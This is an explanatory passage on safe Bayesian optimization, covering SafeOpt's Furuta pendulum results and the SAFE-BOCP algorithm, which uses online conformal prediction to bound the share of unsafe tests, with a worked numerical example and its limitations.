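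On a real Furuta pendulum, the method chose among 10,201 controller settings and made 20 tests without violating the limits on the pendulum's two angles. The best controller it found made the pole swing much less than the initial controller did. The safe set is not guaranteed to keep growing, because the method treats a safe setting as an expander if it is the closest safe setting to some uncertified one, without checking whether a measurement there could certify any new settings.

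### Limiting the share of unsafe tests

One can also make no assumption about the safety function and accept some failures. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) describes problems that allow a limited number of failures. A crashed computer simulation, for example, wastes time and money but harms nobody.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents SAFE-BOCP, an algorithm for problems of this kind. Online conformal prediction adjusts a model's uncertainty intervals according to how often its earlier predictions failed. SAFE-BOCP uses the GP-only rule but changes β after every test, so that at most a chosen share α of the T tests in a run is unsafe.

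It does this with a running score c. In a simple version, c starts at 0 and changes after each test by

c_{t+1} = c_t + e_t − a, where a = (αT − 2)/(T − 1).

Here e_t is 1 if the test was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. When c is between 0 and 1, β is set so that a normal variable falls within β standard deviations of its mean with probability c. If c is 0 or less, β is 0, and the algorithm accepts any setting whose predicted value is at or above the threshold. If c is 1 or more, β is infinite and only the seed remains in the safe set.

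With 100 tests and α = 0.1, a is 0.081. One unsafe test at the start raises c to 0.92 and β to 1.75, and β takes 12 safe tests to return to 0. Two unsafe tests in a row raise c to 1.84, and the algorithm then has to test the seed 11 times before it can try any other point.

As long as a is positive, c can rise only when it is below 1, so it always stays below 2 − a. At the end of the run, c equals the number of unsafe tests minus aT, so the number of unsafe tests is less than 2 − a + aT, which equals αT. In this example, at most nine tests can be unsafe. If the readings are exact and the seed is safe, this limit holds with certainty for any safety function, even if the GP is completely wrong. With noisy readings it holds with probability 1 − δ, and the user must know how likely the noise is to make a reading much too high.

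A summary from King's College London, where SAFE-BOCP was developed, reports that the method kept the share of unsafe film recommendations within its target, while SafeOpt did not. In a chemical reactor problem, SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level, but SafeOpt did so only when the noise was high enough. SafeOpt's formula for β widens the intervals as the noise grows, which may explain this.

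SAFE-BOCP cannot achieve zero failures by setting α very low. If α is below 1/T, a single unsafe test exceeds the limit, and without any assumption about g, no measurement can rule out a sudden drop at the next setting. The algorithm can then keep within the limit only by staying at the seed. The guarantee also does not ensure any expansion or improvement, since a run that never leaves the seed satisfies it.

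The limit also counts all failures equally, however serious they are. In the example with the sudden drop, the algorithm could test 0.65, record a violation and continue more cautiously. That may be acceptable for a film recommendation, but the first violation might destroy a drone.
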